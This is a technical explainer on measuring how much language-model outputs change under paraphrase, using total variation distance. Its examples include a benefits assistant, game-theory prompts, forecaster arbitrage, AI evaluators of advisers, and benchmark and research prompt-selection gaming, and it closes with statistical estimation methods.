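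A system can also reach zero distance in a bad way, by always assuming the same interpretation. Hiremath and Hiremath use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a confident answer to a prompt that has several plausible meanings. In their example, a standard model was 91% confident that "The committee may recommend approval" implied the proposal would be approved. The benefits assistant could avoid both problems by answering either wording with "Is that before or after tax?"

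Nobody can observe the interpretation probabilities directly. Hiremath and Hiremath estimate ambiguity from how much a model's answers vary over repeated runs and, for models that hardly vary, over paraphrases as well. But a model with unstable answers would then make a clear prompt look ambiguous. Asking people what they think the writer meant is slower, but it keeps the test of the prompts separate from the test of the model.

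#### A worst-case theorem that does not follow

Hiremath and Hiremath combine sensitivity and uncertainty in a score, SUA. It is the average distance between the output distributions for a prompt and its rewordings, minus a constant λ times the entropy of the outputs for the original prompt. A high score means that answers shift with the wording while the model appears sure of them. Their main theorem says that

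$$\text{worst-case risk}\le\text{risk on the original prompt}+L\cdot\mathrm{SUA}+\kappa,$$

where risk is the expected loss when the model's most likely answer is compared with a random draw from its own output distribution. L is 1 for TV and a simple right-or-wrong loss, and κ is a correction for neglected interpretations.

The theorem does not follow as stated, because the last step of the proof replaces the largest distance over all rewordings with the average distance. An average is never larger than the maximum, so the resulting upper limit can fall below the worst-case risk. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with certainty to the original prompt and to 19 of its 20 rewordings, but splits evenly between that answer and a wrong one on the twentieth. The worst-case risk is 0.5. The entropy for the original prompt, the risk on it and κ are all zero, so the theorem's limit is just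 the average distance, 0.5/20 = 0.025. With the maximum distance, the limit would be 0.5, which equals the worst-case risk. The same step also reverses an inequality about entropy, which can lower the limit further.

The error doesn't affect the definition of a meaning-preserving change. The score might also help predict mistakes. On ambiguous sentence pairs, Hiremath and Hiremath report 0.81 for the score and 0.64 for entropy alone, where 0.5 is chance. But they don't name the model or the datasets, so this result is hard to check.

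### The same payoffs in a different story

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give the most striking example of output changing greatly while payoffs stay fixed. Their data come from *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four games in five social settings, 300 times for each combination, at temperature 0.8. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 5 points if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 2. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

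GPT-4's reconstructed cooperation rate was 0.000 when the setting was a meeting between two chief executives and 0.987 when it was a conversation between friends. With only two possible actions, the total variation distance is the difference between the cooperation rates, so the estimated distance is 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. The table lists the estimated distance for each model and game.

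| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.237 | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| Snowdrift | 0.210 | 0.990 | 0.790 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.433 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 0.243 | 0.000 | 0.140 |

These figures come from models that date from 2023 or earlier. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the rates off published charts and rounded them to counts out of 300; they ran no models themselves. Their main result is that the friends setting raises cooperation by 0.307, which is the average of these differences, 0.438, after a deliberate reduction of 30%. They also chose a contrast likely to be large. Across all five settings, Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 responded more to the game than to the setting, and that every model tended to cooperate more in the talk between friends than in the other settings.

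The prompts, which the preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) prints in full, suggest that the change from executives to friends isn't a paraphrase. In the business version, two firms have neutral relations, and the goal is to earn the largest profit for one's own firm, measured in points. In the friends version, the goal is to choose what most benefits the friendship and fits one's personal values, also measured in points, and the prompt adds that the friend cares about preserving the friendship. The pair fails the standard of same task and constraints because the goal, the relationship and the other player's motives all differ.

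A defender of the payoff standard could argue that the points already include the value of the friendship, so a player should still prefer 10 points to 5. GPT-4 apparently didn't interpret the prompt that way. When asked to explain its choice, it replied that the friendship "would carry weight beyond this interaction", even if it ended up with fewer points. Lorè and Heydari warn that such explanations may not match the process that produced the choice, but it is natural to read the prompt as leaving the friendship's value out of the points.

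Another possible defence of GPT-4 is that the word "friend" is evidence about what the other player will do. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4's play changed when they gave it more information about its opponent, as one would hope. The payoffs show how far this defence can go:

- In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns more on average if the other player cooperates with a probability above 1/6, so trusting a friend is a good reason to cooperate.
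- In Snowdrift the reverse holds: cooperating earns more only if the other player's probability of cooperating is below 1/6. Trusting a friend is a reason to defect, yet GPT-4's cooperation rose from 0.000 to 0.990.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The exception is a player who treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. It would cooperate if it thought the two choices would match with a probability above 80%.

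Models may be open to this last kind of reasoning. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which gives players signals of how similar they are, models cooperated less when the prompt emphasized the players' differences instead of what they had in common. But if only points count, simply expecting friends to cooperate cannot justify GPT-4's two largest shifts, which the changed goal explains better.

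Newer experiments keep more of the prompt fixed and find smaller effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma under a plain, a moralised and a risk-focused description. All three descriptions kept the same payoffs, and the plain and moralised versions also set the same goal. The largest difference in cooperation between any two descriptions was 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (not statistically significant), 8.8 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because a cooperation rate lies between 0 and 1, the TV between complete ten-round records for GPT-5.2 must be at least about 0.19, and it could be much higher. Lorè and Heydari used a single round rather than a repeated game, so the smaller numbers do not establish that models have become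 more robust.

The payoff standard also has a problem that better-matched prompts would not fix. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Prisoner's Dilemmas as stories about dangerous situations, such as a defence minister deciding whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. On average, both copies of a model cooperated in 47% of these cases. Given only the payoffs, the models scored an average of 91% for playing the equilibrium, which is to defect. A table of two players' payoffs leaves out the civilians whom the weapons might kill. Unless the payoffs account for everyone the decision affects, a system would be wrong to treat the story and the table alike.

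### Chains of small rewordings

Suppose the benefits assistant must give exactly the same distribution of answers to any two prompts that differ only by a small rewording. An applicant's "£900 a month" can become "£900 or so a month", then "£900 or a bit more", then "around £950", and so on up to £3,000. If a reader would accept each change as too small to matter, all the prompts in the chain must receive the same distribution, so the assistant can't distinguish a low income from a high one.

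A positive ε allows gradual change. By the triangle inequality, n steps of at most ε can move the probability of approval by at most nε. With ε = 0.05, going from 95% approval to 5% takes

$$n\ge\frac{0.95-0.05}{0.05}=18$$

steps. If a chain of only ten small rewordings connects an eligible claim to an ineligible one, their approval rates can differ by at most 50 percentage points, so the assistant will often get at least one of the two wrong. A deterministic assistant is worse off, because any ε below 1 forces it to give the same decision along the entire chain.

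The argument depends on a standard under which each step is acceptable but the combined change is not. Readers' judgements of intent behave like this, as do cut-offs on the distance between texts. Hiremath and Hiremath's definition has the same weakness. If each rewording may shift the distribution of interpretations by 0.05, then 18 rewordings can turn a message that 95% of readers take to mean pay before tax into one that 5% do. Requiring the same truth conditions avoids this problem, because if the first prompt has the same truth conditions as the second, and the second has the same as the third, then the first also has the same as the third.

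A standard with that property stops the chain where a fact changes, here at "£900 or so", which allows incomes that "£900" does not. The requirement then keeps the answers to any two prompts with the same facts within ε of each other, however many rewordings separate the prompts, and sets no limit when the facts differ. But somebody has to decide whether "£900" and "£900 or so" count as the same income. An agency could reasonably treat them as the same, for instance by rounding every stated income to the nearest £50, but it would then have to accept that answers could jump at £925.

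## How does paraphrase robustness limit manipulation and gaming?

Two kinds of people can exploit a system that is sensitive to wording. Some are subject to its decisions and look for the wording that serves them best. They include benefits applicants, litigants, authors whose papers it reviews, and advisers whose pay depends on its verdicts. Others control the prompt and look for the wording that gives them the result they want. A researcher may need a significant finding, and a vendor may want a high benchmark score.

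At robustness level ε, switching between equivalent prompts raises an applicant's or a researcher's expected payoff by at most ε times the range of possible payoffs. But an applicant's payoff usually depends on a single decision, while a researcher's may depend on thousands of outputs, so a small ε gives much less protection against the researcher.

### When it pays to search for a better wording

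In the benefits example, where an approval is worth £10,000, the wording with a 0.70 chance of approval is worth £1,500 more than the one with a 0.55 chance. Suppose an applicant doesn't know which wording is better, and each test run of the assistant costs a penny. About 160 runs of each wording, costing £3.20, will detect the difference with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the assistant satisfies ε = 0.01, the better wording is worth at most £100 more. Detecting that difference near an approval rate of one half takes about 39,000 runs of each wording, or £785, so the applicant would do better to send either version without testing. In general, halving ε halves the most that a search can gain and roughly quadruples its cost.

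A firm that files claims for many people can spread the cost of testing across them. At ε = 0.01, it recovers the £785 after eight similar claims, and over 1,000 claims it gains up to £100,000 for its clients. A firm with records of past decisions may not need to pay for test runs. When testing is costly, the gains therefore go to claims agencies, law firms and other repeat users, and if the budget for awards is fixed, other applicants receive less. If the agency making the awards tries to stop the search by charging for queries or limiting their number, it will deter individual applicants first. A smaller ε reduces the gain per claim for everyone.

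People can also use rewording to weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, where one success may be all they need.

### Trading against an inconsistent forecaster

Suppose a forecasting system sets prices for a contract that pays £1 if a certain bill becomes law this year. It quotes 0.60 for one wording of the question and 0.45 for another, and it will buy or sell one contract at either price. A trader buys a contract from the system for £0.45 and sells it an identical one for £0.60:

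| | Bill passes | Bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract bought at £0.45 | +£0.55 | −£0.45 |
| Contract sold at £0.60 | −£0.40 | +£0.60 |
| Total | +£0.15 | +£0.15 |

Through this trade, called arbitrage, the trader makes £0.15 whatever happens and needs no opinion about the bill. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of real prediction markets, says that arbitrage opportunities arise when identical assets have different prices and that the resulting trades help correct those prices. A system can protect itself with a margin. If it sells 0.05 above its forecast and buys 0.05 below, the sure profit falls to £0.05.

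The figure of 0.15 is the total variation distance (TV) between the two forecasts, each treated as a distribution over "passes" and "fails". The TV between the system's output distributions is a different quantity, which equals 1 if the system always prints 0.60 for one wording and 0.45 for the other.

An output TV of zero wouldn't make the system safe either. Suppose it prints 0.45 or 0.60 with equal probability, whatever the wording. The output distributions for any two paraphrases are then identical, but two requests produce different quotes half the time. A trader can lock in £0.15 whenever the quotes differ, an average of £0.075 per pair of requests. To prevent this, the system also has to store and reuse its earlier quote, or withdraw it before giving a new one.

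In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the idea of arbitrage to test whether a model's forecasts are consistent. They took forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. An LLM wrote related questions for ten logical checks, and another LLM call rejected those that didn't have the intended relationship. The paraphrase check requires the forecaster to give two equivalent questions the same probability.

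They scored each pair of answers by the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker, a program that moves its price as people trade. If the forecaster gives probabilities a and b to the same event, their definition leads to

$$V(a,b)=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{ab}+\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right).$$

For forecasts of 0.60 and 0.45, V is about 0.023. This is smaller than the 0.15 difference between them because the price moves against the trader during the trade. A pair fails the check if V is at least 0.01, roughly the value for 0.50 and 0.60. Every pair that differs by 0.10 or more fails, and so do some closer pairs near 0 or 1, such as 0.01 and 0.04.

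OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the paraphrase check on 56% of the pairs from forecasting websites and 53% of those from news articles. V averaged 0.07 and 0.06, respectively. Since V is at least the square of the difference between the two forecasts, the average difference was at most about 0.27.

Some of these failures probably have nothing to do with wording. Paleka and colleagues say that a forecaster's answers to the same question are never perfectly consistent across runs, and a comparison of one forecast per wording includes this variation.

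Passing the check is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster that always answers 50% passes. Across the forecasters in the study, the correlation between paraphrase violations and forecasting error was 0.57 on the website questions but 0.13 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tried replacing a model's forecast with the price that the arbitrage trade would lead to. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the correction but didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

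One round of this correction can leave the original gap unchanged. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting each of the first two forecasts against the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which are still 0.10 apart. Repeated rounds reduced the inconsistency further but took more computation.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that for most models, calibration stays stable when the prompt varies. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur over many questions, so it can stay the same even if a new prompt raises half of the forecasts by 0.15 and lowers the other half by 0.15. A trader could profit from every one of those changes. The result is good news for users who care about average quality, but it doesn't rule out arbitrage on single questions.

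*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures arbitrage directly, although with related questions instead of paraphrases. It put 14 questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B on each of 100 stock-days. The average guaranteed profit was about £2.07 per £1,000 staked, and it was at least £10 per £1,000 on six stock-days. Trading costs could easily remove the average profit, but rounding cannot explain it, because rounding could produce at most £0.05 per £1,000. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) attributes such inconsistencies to people asking these forecasters each question separately, with nothing to make the answers agree.

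### Advisers who are paid by an AI evaluator

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers organisations that pay for advice written in ordinary language. Several advisers submit reports, the organisation makes a decision, and an evaluator, often a language model, later determines what each adviser earns. In the paper's main example, companies compete to migrate a production system and describe their skills, plans and expected completion times. Their reports should affect which company gets the job, but the winner's report shouldn't affect the later judgement of whether it did the job well.

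His design separates these two kinds of influence:

1. A converter turns each report into an official record of claims, forecasts and sources, following published rules.
2. The organisation makes its decision from all the records.
3. For each adviser, an evaluator produces a label, such as "finished on time", from evidence outside that adviser's own report. The evidence might come from hidden tests or a later audit.
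4. The adviser's payment depends on the official record, the decision and the label.

Paraphrase matters at the first step. Let h(r) be the record that the converter makes from report r, and let φ(s) be the record that an adviser with information s ought to end up with. Della Penna calls the report faithful if

$$h(r)=\varphi(s).$$

If all later steps use only the official records, any two faithful reports lead to the same decision, labels and payments. An honest adviser then gains nothing by polishing the wording. Della Penna says this makes paraphrase robustness a precise requirement, namely that reports with the same meaning must map to the same official record.

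This result follows from the definition of "faithful" and doesn't show that any real converter meets the requirement. Suppose the converter records "ten days at the very most, probably nine" as ten days and "probably nine days, and no more than ten" as nine. If the rules require the most likely completion time, only the second report is recorded faithfully, and an honest adviser who wrote the first could lose money. So the converter needs its own paraphrase test. If the converter is a language model whose records of two equivalent reports differ by a TV of η, the payoff bound allows the expected payments to differ by up to an additional η times the full range of payments.

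#### When the evaluator sees some of the report

Complete separation may be impractical. For instance, the evaluator might see a badly redacted transcript. Della Penna therefore compares the actual label with a reference label, which someone produces without using the adviser's report. Once the decision is fixed, ε is the largest TV distance between the distributions of these two labels. L limits how much the payment can depend on the label. If the payment always lies between two fixed amounts, L can be the difference between them.

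Two faithful reports produce the same record, so they lead to the same decision and the same reference distribution. Each report's actual label distribution lies within ε of that reference. By the triangle inequality, the two actual distributions lie within 2ε of each other, and the payoff bound then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{payment}\mid r]-\mathbb{E}[\text{payment}\mid r']\big|\le 2L\varepsilon.$$

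For a bonus between £0 and £1,000 and ε = 0.02, two faithful reports can differ by at most £40 in expected payment.

The leak also adds at most 2Lε to the incentive to be dishonest. Suppose that under the reference label, an honest report earns at least m more than any dishonest one, and that the adviser could gain up to D from the decision itself, for example by winning the contract. Honesty remains the best choice whenever m > D + 2Lε. Larger bonuses can outweigh D, but they don't help against the leak, because they raise L along with m.

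Random audits help. If the organisation uses the reference label with probability p, and the adviser cannot predict or influence when it does so, ε falls to (1 − p)ε. With m = £30, D = 0 and 2Lε = £40, it is enough to audit slightly more than a quarter of the reports.

#### Why this ε is a different measure

The ε in *Beyond Self-Resolution* measures a report's influence on the label that determines its author's pay, together with any fixed bias in the evaluator. It doesn't measure the distance between paraphrases, and either quantity can be zero when the other isn't. Suppose the reference label is a fair coin toss between "success" and "failure", but the actual evaluator returns "success" with probability 0.52 whatever the adviser writes. Wording has no effect on the label, yet ε is 0.02, and an adviser can profit by always predicting success. Now suppose the evaluator is perfect, but the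 converter makes different records from two equivalent reports, so the organisation hires a different company depending on which report it receives. The wording changes the decision, yet ε is 0 because it compares labels only after the decision is fixed.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* is theoretical: it proposes experiments, including one that keeps a report's facts fixed while varying their order and presentation, but doesn't run them. Della Penna's earlier paper, *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (2024), relies on a language model to interpret the reports, select the outcome and assign the payments. It never mentions paraphrase, and it treats any report that differs from the adviser's true information as a misreport. Read literally, that would include an honest rewording. The earlier paper does suggest an intermediate representation for reports, which is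 similar to the official records in *Beyond Self-Resolution*.

### Choosing the prompt that gives the right result

The organisation in Della Penna's design could also game the decisions, because it writes the rules that the language model applies. It could draft several equivalent versions and keep the one that favours a preferred bidder. Della Penna proposes measuring the TV distance between the decisions that two versions produce, and notes that such a test must distinguish harmless rewording from a real change in the rules.

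Vendors can choose prompts for benchmarks in a similar way. Suppose a vendor compares its own model A with a competitor's model B and picks a wording for each. If the average TV between equivalent prompts is at most ε_A for model A and ε_B for model B, the choice of wording can change the expected difference in accuracy by at most

$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B.$$

If both limits are 0.02, wording alone cannot create an expected lead of more than four percentage points. The vendor can usually test wordings on its own model cheaply, while a customer who wants to check the claim has to pay for every run. Robustness helps the customer because a large enough lead is credible even if the vendor tried hundreds of prompts.

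#### Small changes can produce a significant finding

How much a researcher gains from a result may depend on whether it is statistically significant. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 social media posts as hostile or not, 5,000 from supporters of each of two parties, and there is no true difference between the parties. With the original prompt, the model labels each post hostile with probability 0.50. A reworded prompt raises this probability to 0.51 for one party's posts and lowers it to 0.49 for the other's, so the total variation distance between the model's outputs under the two prompts is only 0.01 for every post.

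The expected difference between the parties is now 2 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of its random variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{5{,}000}+\frac{0.25}{5{,}000}}=0.01,$$

or 1 percentage point. The probability of a significant difference at the usual 5% level therefore rises from 5% to about 52%. The payoff bound still holds, but the relevant output is the complete set of 10,000 labels, for which the TV can be far above 0.01. The standard error shrinks as the dataset grows, so a larger study needs a smaller ε per label to be equally safe.

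#### Evidence from replicated studies

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They use "LLM hacking" to mean false findings that result from how researchers set up a language model. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging the ideology of party manifestos or the stance of tweets. They wrote five to seven prompts for each task, 199 in total, and ran 18 models at temperature 0 to produce 13 million labels.

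They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

The table shows how much someone could gain by choosing the combination. The first column of figures is an average calculated from the error rates listed for the 18 models. The second is the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination gave the wrong conclusion.

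| Wrong conclusion | Average over combinations | Possible with at least one combination |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference where the human labels show none | 29% | 94.4% |
| Missing a difference that the human labels show | 39% | 98.1% |
| Finding a significant difference in the opposite direction | 8% | 68.3% |

With only the seven best models, the average chance of a false difference was about 27%, and a researcher could obtain one for 69.7% of the hypotheses. For missed differences, the figures were about 33% and 68.1%. Using only good models therefore makes this kind of gaming harder but doesn't prevent it.

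These numbers do not isolate the effect of paraphrase or measure TV distance. Most hypotheses had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, and even the seven best models gave 35 or more. Only 72 of the 199 prompts were paraphrases that Baumann and colleagues generated. Others differed in the amount of detail or included worked examples, which add information. The rates above come from choosing the model as well as the prompt, so they don't test the abstract's claim that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to present virtually anything as significant.

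Baumann and colleagues report that minor rewordings of a prompt can drastically change outputs. In their statistical model of which conclusions were wrong, however, two features of the prompt, its level of detail and whether it included examples, together accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variance. This analysis compares broad styles of prompt, and two paraphrases of the same style can still give different labels. It also accounts separately for labelling accuracy, which itself depends on the prompt. The result therefore shows that choosing a better style of prompt gives little protection against wrong conclusions, but it provides little evidence about how much a researcher could gain by trying several wordings.

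Honest researchers can also reach wrong conclusions. For a randomly chosen combination, the overall risk ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference. When the human labels gave a result just short of significance, the rate of false differences was close to 70%. As in the example of the social media posts, a small shift was enough to cross the threshold. These rates may be lower today, because the models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are no longer current, and larger models made fewer errors.

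Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings before they start, and report the results for all of them. Researchers then can't choose among them after seeing the results, whatever the model's ε. Baumann and colleagues also found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false differences to around 10%, but such a small sample misses many true differences.

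### False statements, persuasion and repeated attempts

Paraphrase robustness doesn't prevent lying. An applicant who earns £900 a month and writes "£700" has changed a fact, so the requirement doesn't apply. If rewording no longer helps applicants, lying may become relatively more attractive, and only checks such as asking for payslips can prevent it.

The requirement also does not cover added persuasive material. An applicant might truthfully mention a long record of voluntary work that has no bearing on eligibility. An agency can list such additions among the features a decision must ignore, but they can be hard to separate from useful evidence. Della Penna observes that a report can make a model more likely to choose an action without making the action better, and that removing persuasive language can also remove useful nuance.

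Repeated submission works even when TV is zero. Suppose an ineligible claim has a 20% chance of approval under every wording, and the applicant can submit it five times, with independent decisions. The probability of at least one approval is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67.$$

By comparison, a better wording at ε = 0.05 would raise the chance of approval on a single try from 20% to at most 25%. Someone who uses that wording and submits five times could have about a 76% chance of at least one approval, so most of the gain comes from the repetition.

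Evaluators can also exploit repeated sampling, even when a model is robust to paraphrase. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly with probability 0.8, however the questions are worded. A vendor who runs the benchmark 20 times and publishes only the best score will report about 82.4% on average.

A claimant gains nothing by sending an identical copy of a claim to a deterministic system. A system with random output can offer the same protection if the agency applies its first decision to all later versions of the claim. The agency then has to recognise a reworded claim as the same claim, and Della Penna also warns that one person may act under several identities.

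## How is the distance estimated for a real model?

A tester chooses prompts, writes paraphrases of them, checks that the paraphrases are equivalent, and fixes the model's settings and the list of outputs. The tester then collects answers or probabilities under each wording, and finally calculates the distances and their uncertainty. The early steps need the most care because a larger sample cannot correct the error from a faulty paraphrase.

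### Choosing prompts and writing paraphrases

The prompts should resemble the cases that the system will handle. The source of the paraphrases matters just as much, because the distance is averaged over the paraphrases it produces. Errica and colleagues consider a probability distribution over all prompts equivalent to the original. Since this distribution is unknown, they approximate it with an LLM's rephrasings. They found that using more than 30 wordings made little difference.

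Such a sample shows how an LLM rephrases, which may not be how applicants write. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) try to address this with a procedure called AUGMENT, which turns linguists' descriptions of how a particular group of users writes into explicit rules. An LLM then rewrites each text according to the rules, using a few examples as a guide.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each rewrote 120 short passages from BBQ, a benchmark that tests models for stereotypes. Each model wrote up to five versions of every passage for each of five kinds of rewriting.

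### Checking that the paraphrases are equivalent

People then read the paraphrases and accepted only those that followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded like something a real user would write. The table gives the share they accepted and the share they rejected for changing the meaning. The second share is calculated from the published error rates.

| Kind of rewriting | Accepted: GPT-4o | Accepted: DeepSeek-V3 | Meaning changed: GPT-4o | Meaning changed: DeepSeek-V3 |
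|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 84.9% | 65.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Synonyms | 84.3% | 71.0% | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| Active or passive voice | 76.3% | 74.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Formal style | 91.9% | 88.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| African American English | 63.6% | 80.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The figures in the last two columns are probably too low. The readers gave each rejected paraphrase only one error label, and a broken instruction took priority over a changed meaning. For example, GPT-4o often left out substantial parts of a passage when changing its voice, and the readers recorded this as a failure to follow instructions.

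Chataigner and colleagues also tried to automate the check with scores for textual similarity and fluency. No single cut-off separated good paraphrases from bad ones for all five kinds of rewriting, and one popular similarity score was high for nearly everything. They recommend adding human checks for each kind. When no paraphrase of a passage passed the filters, they kept the original. That keeps a benchmark complete, but in a test of total variation distance (TV) it would lower the average by adding pairs with distance zero.

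Bad paraphrases that slip through raise the measured distance. Suppose 7% of the accepted paraphrases change the meaning, and the model rightly answers them differently, at an average distance of 0.6. They add about 0.04 to the overall average, and one of them can set the worst-case distance. So it makes sense for people to reread the paraphrases with the largest distances. But they should also read some with small distances, without being told which are which, because otherwise they will tend to throw out the results that count against the system.

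### Fixing the settings and the outputs

Both wordings should be tested with the same model version, developer instructions, temperature, limit on reply length and, where the service offers one, effort setting. Each run should start a new conversation. Sending the wordings in random order also helps. If the provider updates the model halfway through, a tester who finished one wording before starting the next will mistake the update for an effect of wording.

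Researchers should write the list of outputs before they collect results, and the list needs a category for replies that fit no other. Errica and colleagues added an "N/A" class for this purpose.

### Exact calculation from answer probabilities

If the answer is a single token and the service returns token probabilities, one query per wording is enough. Suppose the benefits assistant must reply A for approve, B for deny or C for refer. Services usually return natural logarithms, which the tester converts back:

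| Answer | First wording: log-probability | Probability | Second wording: log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.357 | 0.70 | −0.598 | 0.55 |
| B | −1.609 | 0.20 | −1.050 | 0.35 |
| C | −2.303 | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.10 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.15, as before. If several tokens express the same answer, such as "A" and "a", the tester adds their probabilities before taking the differences.

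Many services list only the most likely tokens. The tester can treat all unlisted tokens as one extra output. Suppose the listed tokens account for 98% of the probability under one wording and 97% under the other, leaving remainders of 2% and 3%. The distance over all tokens is then at least the calculated value and at most 0.02 more, because combining the unlisted tokens can hide no more distance than the smaller remainder.

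Comparing a model's probabilities detects changes that comparing only its answers would miss. *Compared to What?* gives the example of a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The TV is 0.10, but a flip rate based on the most likely answer doesn't count the change, because that answer is still "yes".

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of approval depends on that reasoning, so the tester has to run the model many times under each wording. If the service returns probabilities for the final answer, the tester can average them over the runs, which gives a more precise estimate than counting answers.

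### Estimation from samples, and the noise floor

A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate the distance by sampling replies to each wording and counting them. If 35 of 50 replies approve the claim under one wording and 27 of 50 under the other, and the rest deny it, the estimated distance is 0.70 − 0.54 = 0.16.

The difficulty is that chance alone produces differences, and TV counts all of them as positive. Suppose two wordings both give "yes" with probability 0.5, so the true distance is zero. With n answers to each, the difference between the two shares of "yes" has a standard deviation of √(0.5/n). The average size of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the average estimate is about

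$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}.$$

This is the noise floor. It is about 0.08 for 50 answers per wording and about 0.02 for 1,000. With k equally likely outputs instead of two, it rises to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\pi n}},$$

or 0.24 for ten outputs and 50 answers per wording. If the replies are so long that no two are ever identical, the two samples have no reply in common, and the estimate is 1 even when the tester submits the same prompt twice.

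Testing more cases doesn't reduce the upward bias that comes from collecting only a few answers per wording. Suppose a tester collects five answers to each wording of 1,000 borderline claims, estimates a distance for each claim and averages the results. If wording has no effect, the true distance is zero, but the average will still be about 0.25. Using 1,000 claims only makes this wrong figure look precise.

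Subtracting the floor isn't reliable either. If the true approval rates are 0.70 and 0.55 and all other claims are denied, 50 answers per wording give an average estimate of about 0.155. This is close to the true distance of 0.15, because chance rarely reverses a difference this large. Subtracting 0.08 would cut the estimate in half. It is better to measure the floor by comparing two separate sets of answers to the unchanged prompt, and to report it next to the estimate. That comparison also includes rerun variation from the server.

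Sampling noise alone produces a higher estimate for the worst-case distance than for the average distance. Suppose a tester compares 20 paraphrases with an original prompt, using 50 yes/no answers for each wording, and every wording has the same 50:50 distribution. The true distances are all zero, but the largest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.19 on average. A tester who finds an outlier should therefore collect new answers for both that paraphrase and the original, and estimate the distance from those answers alone.

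### Permutation tests and confidence intervals

A permutation test shows whether an estimated distance is larger than chance would explain. The tester puts all the answers in one pile, shuffles them, deals them into two sets of the original sizes and calculates the distance between the sets. If wording makes no difference, the real division is just another random deal. With B shuffles, of which c give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

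$$p=\frac{1+c}{1+B}.$$

For 35 and 27 approvals out of 50, about 15% of shuffles give a distance of 0.16 or more, so the result is compatible with no effect.

It is also compatible with a large effect, since a 95% confidence interval for the distance runs from 0 to about 0.35. A non-significant test therefore doesn't show that a system meets a requirement. To show that, the whole interval has to lie below ε. At ε = 0.05 and an approval rate near one half, this takes about 770 answers per wording, even if both samples have the same approval rate.

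Testing many paraphrases makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* suggests the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each p-value then has to be 0.0025 or less, and the tester needs at least 399 shuffles to get a p-value that small.

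An average over many cases is also uncertain because it depends on which cases the tester happened to choose. *Compared to What?* uses a bootstrap to estimate this uncertainty for measures such as flip rates. It draws a new set of cases from the original set 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. All the wordings of one case stay together in each draw, so an unusually difficult case affects every condition equally.

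### An early pair of scores

The sensitivity and consistency scores of Errica and colleagues were an early attempt to summarise many rewordings in one number. Sensitivity is the scaled entropy of p, the average predicted distribution over C classes:

$$S=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y}p(y)\ln p(y).$$

Suppose a deterministic model sorts a text into one of two classes, and 27 of 30 rewordings give one class while 3 give the other. The sensitivity is 0.47. The average TV is the share of pairs of rewordings that give different classes, which is 81 out of 435, or 0.19. Converting sensitivity to average TV requires the class counts for each text, so a published average sensitivity is not enough.

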